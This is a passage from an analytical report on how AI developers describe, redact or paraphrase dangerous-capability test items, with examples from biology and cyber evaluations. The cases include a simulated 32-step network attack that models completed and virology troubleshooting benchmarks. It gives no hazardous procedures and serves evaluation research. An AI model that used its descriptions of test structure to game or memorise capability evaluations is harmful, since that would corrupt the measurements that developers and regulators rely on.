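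OpenAI took a related precaution when it designed its study. Each of the five tasks concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so that participants could not combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. This design should also limit what a reader can infer about the four withheld tasks from the published one.

### The botulinum "type H" case

Biologists had to decide how much to remove from a dangerous text some years before AI developers did. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health found an unusual strain of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick baby. The strain produced two toxins. One, which the researchers called type H, seemed to be the first new type in over 40 years, and the available antitoxins did not appear to neutralise it.

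Their two papers appeared online in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* on 7 October 2013. The journal normally required authors to deposit genetic sequences in a public database, but let them withhold this one for fear that somebody could use it to make the toxin. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier life-science paper redacted for security reasons. They commended the decision, but asked who would get access to the missing data, how others would confirm the work, and how long the data would be withheld. Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

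*Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2014) left out the sequence but still described which parts of the gene were new and noted that one region resembled type A. By April 2014, Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, was asking whether type H was just a hybrid of known types, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014).

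He was largely right. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received the strain in January 2014. That December, NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the CDC had found the toxin to be a natural combination of two others, and that the antitoxin in the government's stockpile protected mice against it. The full study, by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, came out in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that may have lost potency, though she called this a guess.

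Those studies used a mixture of the strain's two toxins. In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016) switched off the gene for the other toxin to test FA alone. Available antitoxins neutralised FA. It was less potent in mice than type A1, a common form, but surprisingly active in cultured nerve cells.

The original alarm did have some basis, however. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), who include members of the California team, point out that neutralising this toxin takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising type A1. They calculate that one vial might not be enough for some patients. The name is also still in dispute. When the California group published the strain's complete genome themselves, in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium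 botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021), they continued to call the toxin type H.

### What the withholding delayed

The California department withheld the bacterium as well as the sequence. The CDC needed live bacteria to test the antitoxin in the way it did. It first asked for them in 2011, about two years before the papers appeared, and did not get them until 2014. Publishing the sequence in October 2013 would not have given the CDC the strain, so most of the delay in testing the antitoxin came from the refusal to share the strain.

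The missing sequence held up other work. Eric Johnson, whose laboratory at the University of Wisconsin purifies botulinum toxins, told NPR that with the gene he could have produced the toxin and studied it directly, which might have shown whether antitoxin worked against it without needing the strain. Rummel said that even a partial sequence would have helped laboratories identify patients poisoned by the toxin. Neither could check whether the toxin was new. The sequence became public on 11 December 2014, 14 months after the papers. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues (2014) had sequenced the bacterium afresh and published the result in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. Most of them worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Rummel was a co-author. Peer-reviewed evidence that antitoxin worked came six months later, but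 the FDA already knew of the CDC's preliminary results.

The redaction did not delay the warning, and may have let it come out sooner. One peer reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it and proposed publishing everything after a year or two. The editors published the redacted version instead, so other scientists knew by October 2013 of a possible gap in the country's defences.

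The stated reason for a redaction can also be wrong. The department first told the media that it had withheld the sequence because federal agencies asked it to, but later admitted to NPR that this was untrue.

Paul Keim, who co-wrote the 2013 editorial, still thought in 2015 that the journal had been right to redact. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarised, he argued that the mistake was withholding the sequence even from qualified laboratories, which could have received it in confidence. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release.

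Keim's point applies even more strongly to a redacted test item. Once other laboratories had the bacterium, they could read the missing sequence themselves and test the claim that had justified hiding it. No experiment can recover the seven steps and procedures missing from an answer like BAM-23's, so outsiders who haven't seen the original cannot check a developer's claim that they were too dangerous to print, or that they were hard.

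## Describing an item without showing it

A developer that considers even a redacted item too revealing can describe the item instead of printing it. The description can be a paraphrase, which restates the item in other words, or a structural description, which gives only its form.

### Two descriptions of the brewing item

A paraphrase might read:

> A brewer believes, based on her readings, that her beer stopped fermenting too early. The test-taker must decide whether she is right, explain why, and estimate the true gravity.

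A structural description might read:

> The item is one paragraph of text with three figures. The answer is a verdict, an explanation and a number. A full solution takes three steps, each depending on the one before. Graders award up to three points.

Another brewer can tell from the paraphrase what kind of problem this is and list a few things that might have gone wrong. He can't judge how hard it is, because the paraphrase doesn't mention the refractometer. Adding that word would fix this, but it would also reveal nearly everything in the item except its numbers. A paraphrase of a dangerous item also states what the test-taker is trying to achieve, which may be part of the hazard. The structural description is much safer, but it would fit a question about a tax return or a misfiring engine equally well.

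Naming the skill that an item tests makes a structural description more informative, but it can also give away much of the answer. If the description of the brewing item said that it "requires recognising a measurement error", a solver would know that the refractometer reading is inaccurate, because the brewer used no other instrument, and that her conclusion is probably wrong. A web search for refractometers and beer would supply the rest of the answer.

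A reader who doesn't have the item learns much less from the same phrase, because it reveals the solution but not how hard the solution is to find. Suppose the brewer had written down 65 Brix instead of 6.5. That item would also require recognising a measurement error, but most people would notice the error, because fermentation uses up sugar and can't multiply it by five. The phrase would also fit an error that only a few instrument-makers knew about.

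If the item is dangerous, such a phrase could be most useful to an attacker whose procedure keeps failing. Readers would learn more about difficulty from a success rate, such as "three in ten beginners solve it", which would not help an attacker find the solution.

### Thirty-three questions about biological weapons

Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) gives very little detail about a test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Staff with biosecurity experience at the consultancy Deloitte wrote its 33 questions, which cover knowledge of biological weapons and of particular steps in making them. External experts marked the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question. Three groups took the test in the summer of 2024: novices with degrees in science or engineering, an intermediate group with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with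 doctorates in it.

Both models answered 17 of the 33 questions better than the experts. Anthropic would have become concerned at 27.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this test to show how much a missing example can matter. They point out that the questions might ask for facts or for reasoning and planning, that the questions might be precise, with clear criteria for success, or open-ended, and that a good answer might be a high-level summary or a detailed technical account.

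Each of these possibilities changes what 17 out of 33 means. If the questions ask for facts, a model that beats specialists on half of them is useful to an attacker as a reference but doesn't replace judgement. If they ask for plans, the model is doing something that a novice couldn't just look up. A precise question also makes the task easier for the model, because whoever wrote it already knew what to ask, and a real novice might not. An attacker working in a laboratory would get much more from fine technical detail than from a summary.

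Some of the questions were probably open-ended. Each had its own rubric and an expert to apply it, which a question with a fixed one-word answer rarely needs. Anthropic also considers the scores unreliable because people did the marking, which suggests that the answers left room for disagreement. It is unclear from the description how many questions were open-ended, or whether they called for planning.

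The scoring rule is also slightly unclear. Anthropic sets its threshold by the number of questions on which a model "matched or exceeded" the experts, but reports the number it answered "better than experts". If ties count towards the threshold but not the reported number, ten ties among the other 16 questions would have been enough to reach 27. Exact ties would be unusual if Anthropic compared the model with the experts' average score, so the difference is probably just loose wording. One marked answer, shown with the experts' score, would make the rule clear.

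Reed and colleagues recommend publishing an example, redacted if necessary. But the ambiguities they list are all about form, so Anthropic could also have resolved them with a sentence or two of description. It could have said, for instance, that 20 of the questions ask for a plan and that a full answer runs to about a page. Readers would then have to trust Anthropic's idea of a plan, whereas an example would let them judge for themselves.

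In the same report, Anthropic describes six computational biology tasks, developed with Faculty.ai, in much more detail than the 33 questions. The model had to carry out analysis and design in several stages, using specialist software in a closed computing environment and searching large databases. Graders used a continuous scale, so a model could earn partial credit by different routes.

Even an accurate description of the intended work may not match what a model does. Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some of these tasks by searching the literature or remembering published results, without the long reasoning and software use the tasks were meant to require.

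### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) gives a more detailed description. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that this would take people 20 hours.

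Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack.

The institute published more results over the next few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Later that month, AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. These samples are too small to establish which model is better, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

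Full completions and average steps are more informative together than separately. In April, Mythos Preview made ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, or about 220 steps in all. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. So when Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 did. Most of the gap between the two models' averages came from the three complete attempts.

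The AI Security Institute also describes the test conditions. The network had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. The institute therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

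Readers know what counts as finishing, how far a typical attempt got and what help the model had, but not what most of the 32 steps are, which are hard, or whether a model could skip any. An attacker couldn't learn from this how to carry out any of the steps.

### Why structure suits long tasks

In a short question, most of the difficulty is usually in the content. The brewing item is hard because of one fact about alcohol, and a description that leaves out the fact also leaves out the difficulty. In a long task, some of the difficulty comes from the length itself. If a model succeeds at any one step 95% of the time, and can't retry, it will complete a one-step task 95% of the time but a chain of 32 such steps only 19% of the time. Readers can see that source of difficulty without knowing anything about the steps. (Real models can often retry, so they would do better than 19%.)

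A long task also produces partial results. A model that fails The Last Ones might have completed 3 steps or 31, and the number of steps gives readers a much better idea of how close it came than the point or two a model may earn when it fails the brewing item.

### Why a step count can mislead

A step count can mislead because steps may differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a chain has 32 steps and a model finishes it in 30% of attempts. The steps might all be about equally hard, with the model succeeding at each just over 96% of the time. Or 31 steps might be trivial, with the model succeeding at the remaining one only 30% of the time. In the first case, the model has to become slightly more reliable at every step to improve, while in the second it only has to get better at one.

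The average number of completed steps depends on where the hard step falls, so it doesn't settle the question. If the hard step were the fifth, every failed attempt would end after four steps and the average would be about 12. If it were the thirtieth, the average would be about 30, although the task would be no easier to finish. A hard nineteenth step would give an average of 22, the same as Mythos Preview's in April. Many other arrangements would also give 22, so the match is not evidence that the nineteenth step of The Last Ones is the hard one.

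The institute's other cyber range of that period, Cooling Tower, proved harder than the 32-step range, The Last Ones, though the step counts alone would have suggested the opposite. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times but could not complete Cooling Tower. In May, the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

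The count also depends on how finely the author divides the work. "Bottle the beer" could be one step in a brewing task or five: wash the bottles, sanitise them, add sugar, fill them and cap them. The five-step version looks more demanding but involves the same work. Cooling Tower's 7 steps may be larger than those of The Last Ones.

*Introducing SOLVE+*, from the evaluation company Irregular, addresses the same problem from a tester's side. Irregular's SOLVE system rates the difficulty of single cybersecurity tasks. Irregular treats an operation as a chain of these tasks, but says that scoring a whole scenario requires an extended version of the system. This suggests that the number of steps isn't enough to convey a scenario's difficulty, and that testers can't just rate each step and add up the results.

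Some long tasks may not have a step count. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted attack route, so there is presumably no fixed list of steps to count. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* instead gives the number of successful attempts (12 out of 12), the median time (about 15 hours) and the median cost ($168). These figures help estimate what an attack would cost, but they depend on the model's speed and price and don't show how hard the network would be for a person.

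### Estimating human time

An estimate of human time doesn't depend on how a task is divided into steps. The AI Security Institute estimates that The Last Ones would take humans 20 hours, or about 38 minutes per step on average. But it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure, and it refers readers to a separate paper for details of the range. Its April post also doesn't specify how experienced the people would be or whether they would have to discover the route themselves, and following a known route might take only a fraction of the time.

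The AI Security Institute discloses more about another set of tests, its "narrow" suite of shorter, self-contained cybersecurity tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks. For the rest, it used expert estimates, which it says could be too high or too low. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them. Human times are most useful for longer tasks, which are also the hardest to time.

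Even an accurate human time can be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. The institute calls such times "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. In its cybersecurity evaluation of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic grouped challenges by their SOLVE ratings and gave very rough human times for each group, with "easy" meaning less than an hour and a half. Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web application challenges but only 4 of the 7 easy cryptography challenges, even though a single success in 30 attempts counted as solving a challenge.

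Results also depend on how many tokens the model may use. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest narrow tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved all six on every attempt, although the human time for the sixth task was the same.

For short questions that depend on a single fact, the time a person takes is a poor measure of difficulty. A brewer who knows that alcohol affects refractometer readings might finish the brewing item in five minutes, spending most of that time on the correction. One who doesn't know this might also take five minutes and get the wrong answer, or might spend all afternoon on it. Averaging only the successful solvers' times would make the item look quick and easy.

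Testers sometimes describe a task by the experience it requires instead of its length. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require ten years or more. This description is easy to understand and reveals nothing dangerous, but years of experience are only a rough measure of knowledge. Someone who bought a refractometer last month and read the instructions may be able to solve the brewing item when a brewer who has used only hydrometers for 20 years cannot.

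### What a useful description includes

A good structural description states what the model receives, which tools it can use, what form its answer takes, how testers score it, which steps depend on earlier ones, and how long the work takes a person with a stated level of experience. The table applies this list to the brewing item and the two published cases: the 33 questions, as described in Anthropic's report, and The Last Ones, as described in the institute's April and May posts.

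| Field | Brewing item | Bioweapons knowledge questions | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One paragraph with three figures | Not stated | A simulated company network, with access already gained |
| Tools | A calculator | Not stated | Not listed; up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Answer format | A verdict, an explanation and a number | Not stated | No written answer; the model must take over the network |
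| Scoring | Three rubric points | A rubric for each question, applied by external experts | Steps completed, and full completions out of ten |
| Dependence between steps | Each step needs the one before | Not stated | A chain of 32 steps; whether any can be skipped is not stated |
| Human time | About five minutes for someone who knows the effect of alcohol (a guess) | No times, but three groups of people took the test | 20 hours (an estimate) |

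Authors may be most likely to overlook dependence between steps, which can change what a score means. If a task has ten independent steps, a model that gets eight right has completed most of the task. If each step depends on the one before and the model fails the third, its answers to the remaining seven may be worthless, even if they look good. A grader who marks each step separately could still give it nine out of ten.

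The fields for scoring rules and human times rarely reveal anything about the subject, but the field for inputs and tools can. Anyone who read that the brewing item came with a refractometer correction table would know the answer immediately. For a dangerous item, an author can name a broader category, such as "standard laboratory software", and say that the exact list has been withheld.

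## What an example tells the reader about difficulty

A reader who sees a hard-looking example in a model report will probably conclude that the whole test is hard. A test's difficulty affects what a score means, because a model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the ability it measures, but one that fails a very hard test might still help an attacker with easier work.

Even if the printed item is typical of the test, readers can infer from it how hard the test is only if the item's difficulty is visible in its text, they can judge that difficulty, and the author's alterations haven't changed it.

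### One question in two formats

The answer format can account for much of an item's difficulty, as in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the test to measure how well models troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the 2025 version has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

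Testers can ask the same question in two formats. In single-select, the model picks the one correct answer from a list. In multiple-response, which SecureBio recommends, the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Reflection, an AI company, used multiple-response questions in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with four to ten statements per question and no partial credit.

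The brewing item could take either form. A single-select version might offer four explanations for the reading, one of which is that alcohol has distorted it. A solver who would never have thought of alcohol could still recognise the right answer. A multiple-response version might add statements about whether the beer is finished, whether a hydrometer would show the same figure, and whether fresh yeast would help. The solver would have to judge all of them correctly. The paragraph about the brewer would be the same in both versions, so readers who saw only that paragraph could not tell which version was used.

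In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o1 and the newer o3 both scored 59% in the single-select format. SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. Anyone who saw only the single-select scores would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1.

OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole drop from 59% to 44%. But within each format, o1 and o3 answered the same questions, and only the harder format distinguished between them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, the highest score that even a better model could get. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, since about four in ten questions would have to be unanswerable or wrongly keyed. Chance is another possible explanation,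 since a score of 59% on about 320 questions has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way.

The multiple-response format is so demanding because a model must judge every statement in a question correctly. If it judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right with probability *p*ⁿ. If every question had seven statements, o3's score of 44% would mean that it judged about 89% of single statements correctly, and o1's score of 35% would mean about 86%. The nine-point gap between their scores would then reflect a gap of only about three points in accuracy per statement.

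The same calculation changes the meaning of the human scores. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own areas of expertise, which sounds as though they barely knew the subject. With seven statements per question, it would mean that they judged about 81% of statements correctly. (Real errors are not independent and real questions vary in length, so these figures are only rough.)

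Those experts answered in the multiple-response format, so comparing their 22.1% with a model's single-select score would make the model look much further ahead than it was. Reed and colleagues found that this could easily happen with Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report gave a single-select score for the model and no human score, so a reader who looked up the expert average would have found one for a harder test.

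Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that example questions are usually available for some of the biology benchmarks developers use. But Reed and colleagues found none in the three model reports they examined, all of which included some version of the VCT. An example would convey the test's difficulty only if it included the scenario, the full list of statements, and the scoring rule.

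Models have improved since 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio then revised the test and cut it to 279 questions. On the 107 that need no image, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 56.4% for the openly available model GLM-5.2, 52% for Reflection's own Beam and 21.1% for experts. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the questions differ. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard and says it runs every model with the same configuration, which should prevent accidental comparisons between formats.

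### Two tests that sound alike

Readers can learn as little about a test's difficulty from a short description as from a printed question. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents with scientists' requests, describes LAB-Bench as covering "protocol comprehension", among other skills. The paper describes BioLP-bench as measuring understanding of laboratory protocols by injecting errors and seeing whether models detect them. From these descriptions, most readers would expect a model to do about equally well on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench.

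In 2024, GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench.

Part of the gap comes from the format. ProtocolQA was originally multiple-choice, and random guessing would earn about 20%. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed the rest, it would have needed to know about 41% of the answers to score 53%, which is still more than twice its score on BioLP-bench. The answer options also help by showing the solver which parts of the protocol to think about. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* explains that a model taking BioLP-bench has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore harmless changes. It answers in its own words, and another model grades the answer.

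People also scored lower on BioLP-bench than on ProtocolQA, at about 38% and 79%. The comparison is loose because graduate students took BioLP-bench and PhD-level scientists took ProtocolQA, but perhaps BioLP-bench is simply about twice as hard.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was much larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7% on BioLP-bench. It was only five points behind GPT-4o on ProtocolQA but had less than half GPT-4o's score on BioLP-bench. Claude's particular trouble with BioLP-bench could have come from the open-ended answers, the grading or the protocols themselves, and a reader with one example from each test would have had no way to tell which.

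Newer models show a similar pattern on two tests of biology that could matter for misuse. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b have almost identical scores on the WMDP biology questions, at about 86%. On BioLP-bench, however, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 15.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b, a difference well outside the margins of error.

OpenAI later changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. Reed and colleagues praise how clearly OpenAI explained the change and its implications.

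### Judging difficulty by reading

SecureBio's experience with the VCT suggests that even a test's makers, who have read every question and know every answer, can misjudge its difficulty. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. When virologists then took the test, they did worse than SecureBio had expected.

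SecureBio did not publish a forecast, so it is unclear how far off its expectations were. The scoring rule may have contributed to the error. A virologist may correctly identify what went wrong in a question and still lose the point by misjudging one of the other statements. People who judge an item by its main idea would tend to underestimate how often that happens.

Researchers can measure this kind of judgement by asking people to predict the success rate for each item and correlating the predictions with the actual rates. But the correlation can be high even when all the predictions are too high or too low. Suppose experts predict that 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of brewers will solve four items, and the true figures are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The correlation is 1.0 because the experts ranked and spaced the items correctly, even though every prediction is 30 points too high. Someone choosing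 the hardest item for an exam could rely on these experts, but someone reading a single printed example needs an accurate estimate of that item's success rate.

How difficult an example seems also depends on the reader's own expertise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the VCT, about one and a half times the experts' average, but about a quarter of the virologists beat it on the questions matched to their expertise. One of them might well find a sample question straightforward, while a colleague with the same job title would be stuck.

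Printing the answer also makes the difficulty harder to judge. Once readers know that alcohol distorts refractometer readings, the brewer's mistake looks obvious, and they can easily overestimate how many people would have caught it. A report can reduce this problem by printing the answer on a later page and inviting readers to attempt the question first.

### Hard for people, easy for models

Even if a reader can judge how hard an item would be for a person, it may not be equally hard for the model the report is about.

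SecureBio has three question-and-answer tests besides the VCT. World-Class Biology tests very specialised knowledge, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses whose misuse is especially worrying, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine methods. The table combines figures from the *Beam Model Technical Report* and SecureBio's April 2026 assessment. For three of the tests, the report gives a score that the typical expert fell below instead of the expert average.

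| Test | Experts | Beam | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology | Below 14% | 37.9% | 53.2% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21–22% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Below 31% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Below 33% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

World-Class Biology was the hardest of the four tests for both experts and Beam. GPT-5.5 did about as well on it as on the VCT. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on it (68%) than on molecular biology (60%) or the VCT (54%).

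The tests' different formats don't fully explain this. World-Class Biology has open-ended questions scored with a rubric, while the other tests require an exact set of statements. The open-ended format may well favour models, but experts answered those questions too and did worse on them than on any other test.

SecureBio's interpretation of the original VCT results offers a better explanation. Each answer key reflects a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contain that consensus, scattered across papers, forums and patents. An item can be hard for people because very few have come across the relevant fact, but a model's training data are much more likely to include it. The rarity of a fact makes an example look impressive to a reader, but it may be a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly.

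Models also fail in ways that a reader could not predict from the biology in a task. In SecureBio's tests of multi-step computer work, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted a program with the wrong indentation, which a programmer would fix in seconds. Beam ran out of time on 2 of 30 attempts at a DNA design task after repeatedly calling its tools with incorrect arguments.

These comparisons use average scores on whole tests, which don't show whether the same items are hard for people and models. In the VCT, for example, most models might also fail the questions that most virologists get wrong, even though models get more questions right overall. SecureBio would have to compare success rates item by item to find out.

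### Alterations that leave difficulty alone

A stand-in or otherwise altered task is as hard as its original only if the solver still has to take the hard step. In the brewing item, the author could make the brewer a man, name the style of beer or change the readings from 12.4 and 6.5 Brix to 13.0 and 6.8. With the new readings, the apparent gravity would be 1.027 and the true gravity about 1.013, so the beer would still be finished and the brewer would still think it was stuck. None of these changes would make the item easier, because the solver would still have to know how alcohol affects a refractometer reading. Replacing the word "refractometer" would remove that difficulty.

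Even when the hard step survives, the difficulty can shift, as it did between the beer and cider items.

Redaction can easily change the difficulty of a multiple-response item by accident. Suppose an author prints a VCT-style question but cuts six of its ten statements because they mention sensitive methods. The remaining statements are unchanged, but a solver who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get the four-statement version right 66% of the time and the ten-statement version only 35% of the time. The author could show readers that the real task was longer by marking where statements were removed and saying how many.

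Cutting statements can also remove the one that most people get wrong, which would make the printed item easier than the calculation suggests. If the cuts remove only statements that everyone gets right, the printed item will be about as hard as the original despite being much shorter.

SecureBio's tests give no support for the assumption that a dangerous item is harder than its harmless stand-in. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers viruses that experts chose for their potential use in weapons, whereas the VCT excludes openly hazardous material. Experts, Beam and GPT-5.5 all seem to have done worse on the VCT. The difference is uncertain, because Beam was tested on only about 100 questions from each test, so its nine-point gap could reflect which questions were included, and GPT-5.5's VCT score includes questions with images. Still, swapping a dangerous virus for a harmless one could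 plausibly make an item harder, for instance if scientists have published less about the harmless virus.

### Numbers to print beside an example

A few figures can supply much of what the text of an example leaves out. For the brewing item, a developer might print the following label, in which all the figures are invented:

The example is harder than 30 of the test's 48 items. Of 50 professional brewers, 45 answered it correctly, compared with 15 of 50 beginners. The median time was 6 minutes for correct answers and 5 minutes for incorrect ones. Two earlier models attempted it ten times each. Model A was never correct, Model B was correct nine times, and neither refused.

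Readers can judge how hard the test is from the two human success rates, but not from a rank alone, such as the 54th-percentile label on BAM-23. The rates also show that the item depends on knowledge that brewers have and beginners mostly lack. If professionals had done no better than beginners, readers would have reason to suspect an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key. SecureBio noticed a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key.

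People who got the item wrong answered about as quickly as those who got it right, so most of them probably didn't struggle with the problem but answered confidently and were mistaken. This suggests that the item contains a trap. If the incorrect answers had taken an hour, the item would more likely involve long or difficult work. Success rates can't show this difference, and neither can a single average time for everyone.

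These figures don't reveal the refractometer or anything else about the solution. A reader with the whole item would learn from the times that it probably contains a trap, but not where the trap is.

Success rates for single items need to be reported with the number of people who attempted them. SecureBio gives its experts only the questions that match their expertise, so few people may have answered any one question. If two out of six virologists solve an item, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and reporting "2 of 6" instead of "33%" makes that uncertainty obvious. In the April 2026 assessment, the only expert to outscore GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology had answered two questions in their field.

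Results from earlier models are much easier to collect, and they matter most to a reader who wants to know what has changed. If the earlier Model A failed every time and the newer Model B nearly always succeeds, the task shows something models have recently learned to do. If both succeed, the task is a poor illustration of the new model's abilities, however hard it looks.

Developers have to state how they counted these results. Beam's DNA design task had ten target sequences, with three attempts at each. Beam succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it completed (82%) and solved every target at least once. A report could therefore accurately describe the task as one that Beam "sometimes fails" or one that it "can always do". Counting the two attempts that ran out of time as failures would lower the success rate to 77%.

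Reports should give the refusal rate separately, because a score can mislead whether it counts refusals as wrong answers or leaves them out. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but its accuracy on the ones it answered was higher than GPT-5.5's.

The label should also state whether the figures describe the original item or the printed version. If the developer has altered the item, it can run the same models on both versions. If five models averaged 30% on the original and 75% on the printed version, readers would know that the printed version is much easier, and the developer could look for a version closer in difficulty before publishing. Because the printed version is safe, the developer can also give it to people without clearance to see the original, or let outsiders repeat the trial.

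## What an example tells the reader about validity

Suppose a model report prints an item about growing a virus, and the model answered it correctly. Many readers will conclude that the test measures an ability to help make biological weapons. That conclusion assumes that the item matches a step an attacker would have to carry out, that a right answer requires the ability in question, and that success on paper carries over to practice.

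The brewing item shows how one premise can hold while the others fail. Suppose a report uses it to claim that a high-scoring model could help a beginner rescue a failing batch. Brewers need to work out whether a fermentation is stuck, so the content matches a real step. But a solver can earn two of the three points by guessing a normal final gravity, so a good score doesn't require knowing how alcohol affects a refractometer. And a solver who knows this may still be unable to guide a beginner through restarting a fermentation.

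A printed example is most useful for checking whether an item's content matches a step in the real task, because readers can see what the item is about. If the item has an obvious shortcut, the example can also show that a correct answer doesn't require the ability being tested. It gives almost no evidence about whether success on a written test carries over to practice.

### Matching a step in an attack

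Substitution removes the content readers would need to check. The cider item shows how a solver has to reason, but readers have to take the author's word that brewers face the same problem. If the original item is dangerous, they have to take the developer's word that it covers a real step in making a weapon.

Redaction usually leaves the general kind of work visible. Readers of BAM-23, the redacted example in the STREAM standard, can tell that it involves modifying a pathogen. But they can't judge its relevance to a real threat, because that depends on the missing words. The visible text would be the same whether the hidden characteristic mattered greatly to an attacker or not at all.

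Explaining how a test relates to a threat model can help readers judge its validity. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the AI capabilities it would require, and to explain why each test is a suitable measure. In their invented example, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for this group, so the test asks troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. The developer also acknowledges that the test doesn't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

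Readers can compare a printed item with a statement like this. A question about why a cell culture keeps dying would fit the statement, but one about historical weapons programmes would not, because knowing the history doesn't help anyone with laboratory techniques. Even a stand-in is easier to judge when readers know which barrier it should involve. Readers still depend on the developer's account of the attack, but outside experts can at least dispute it.

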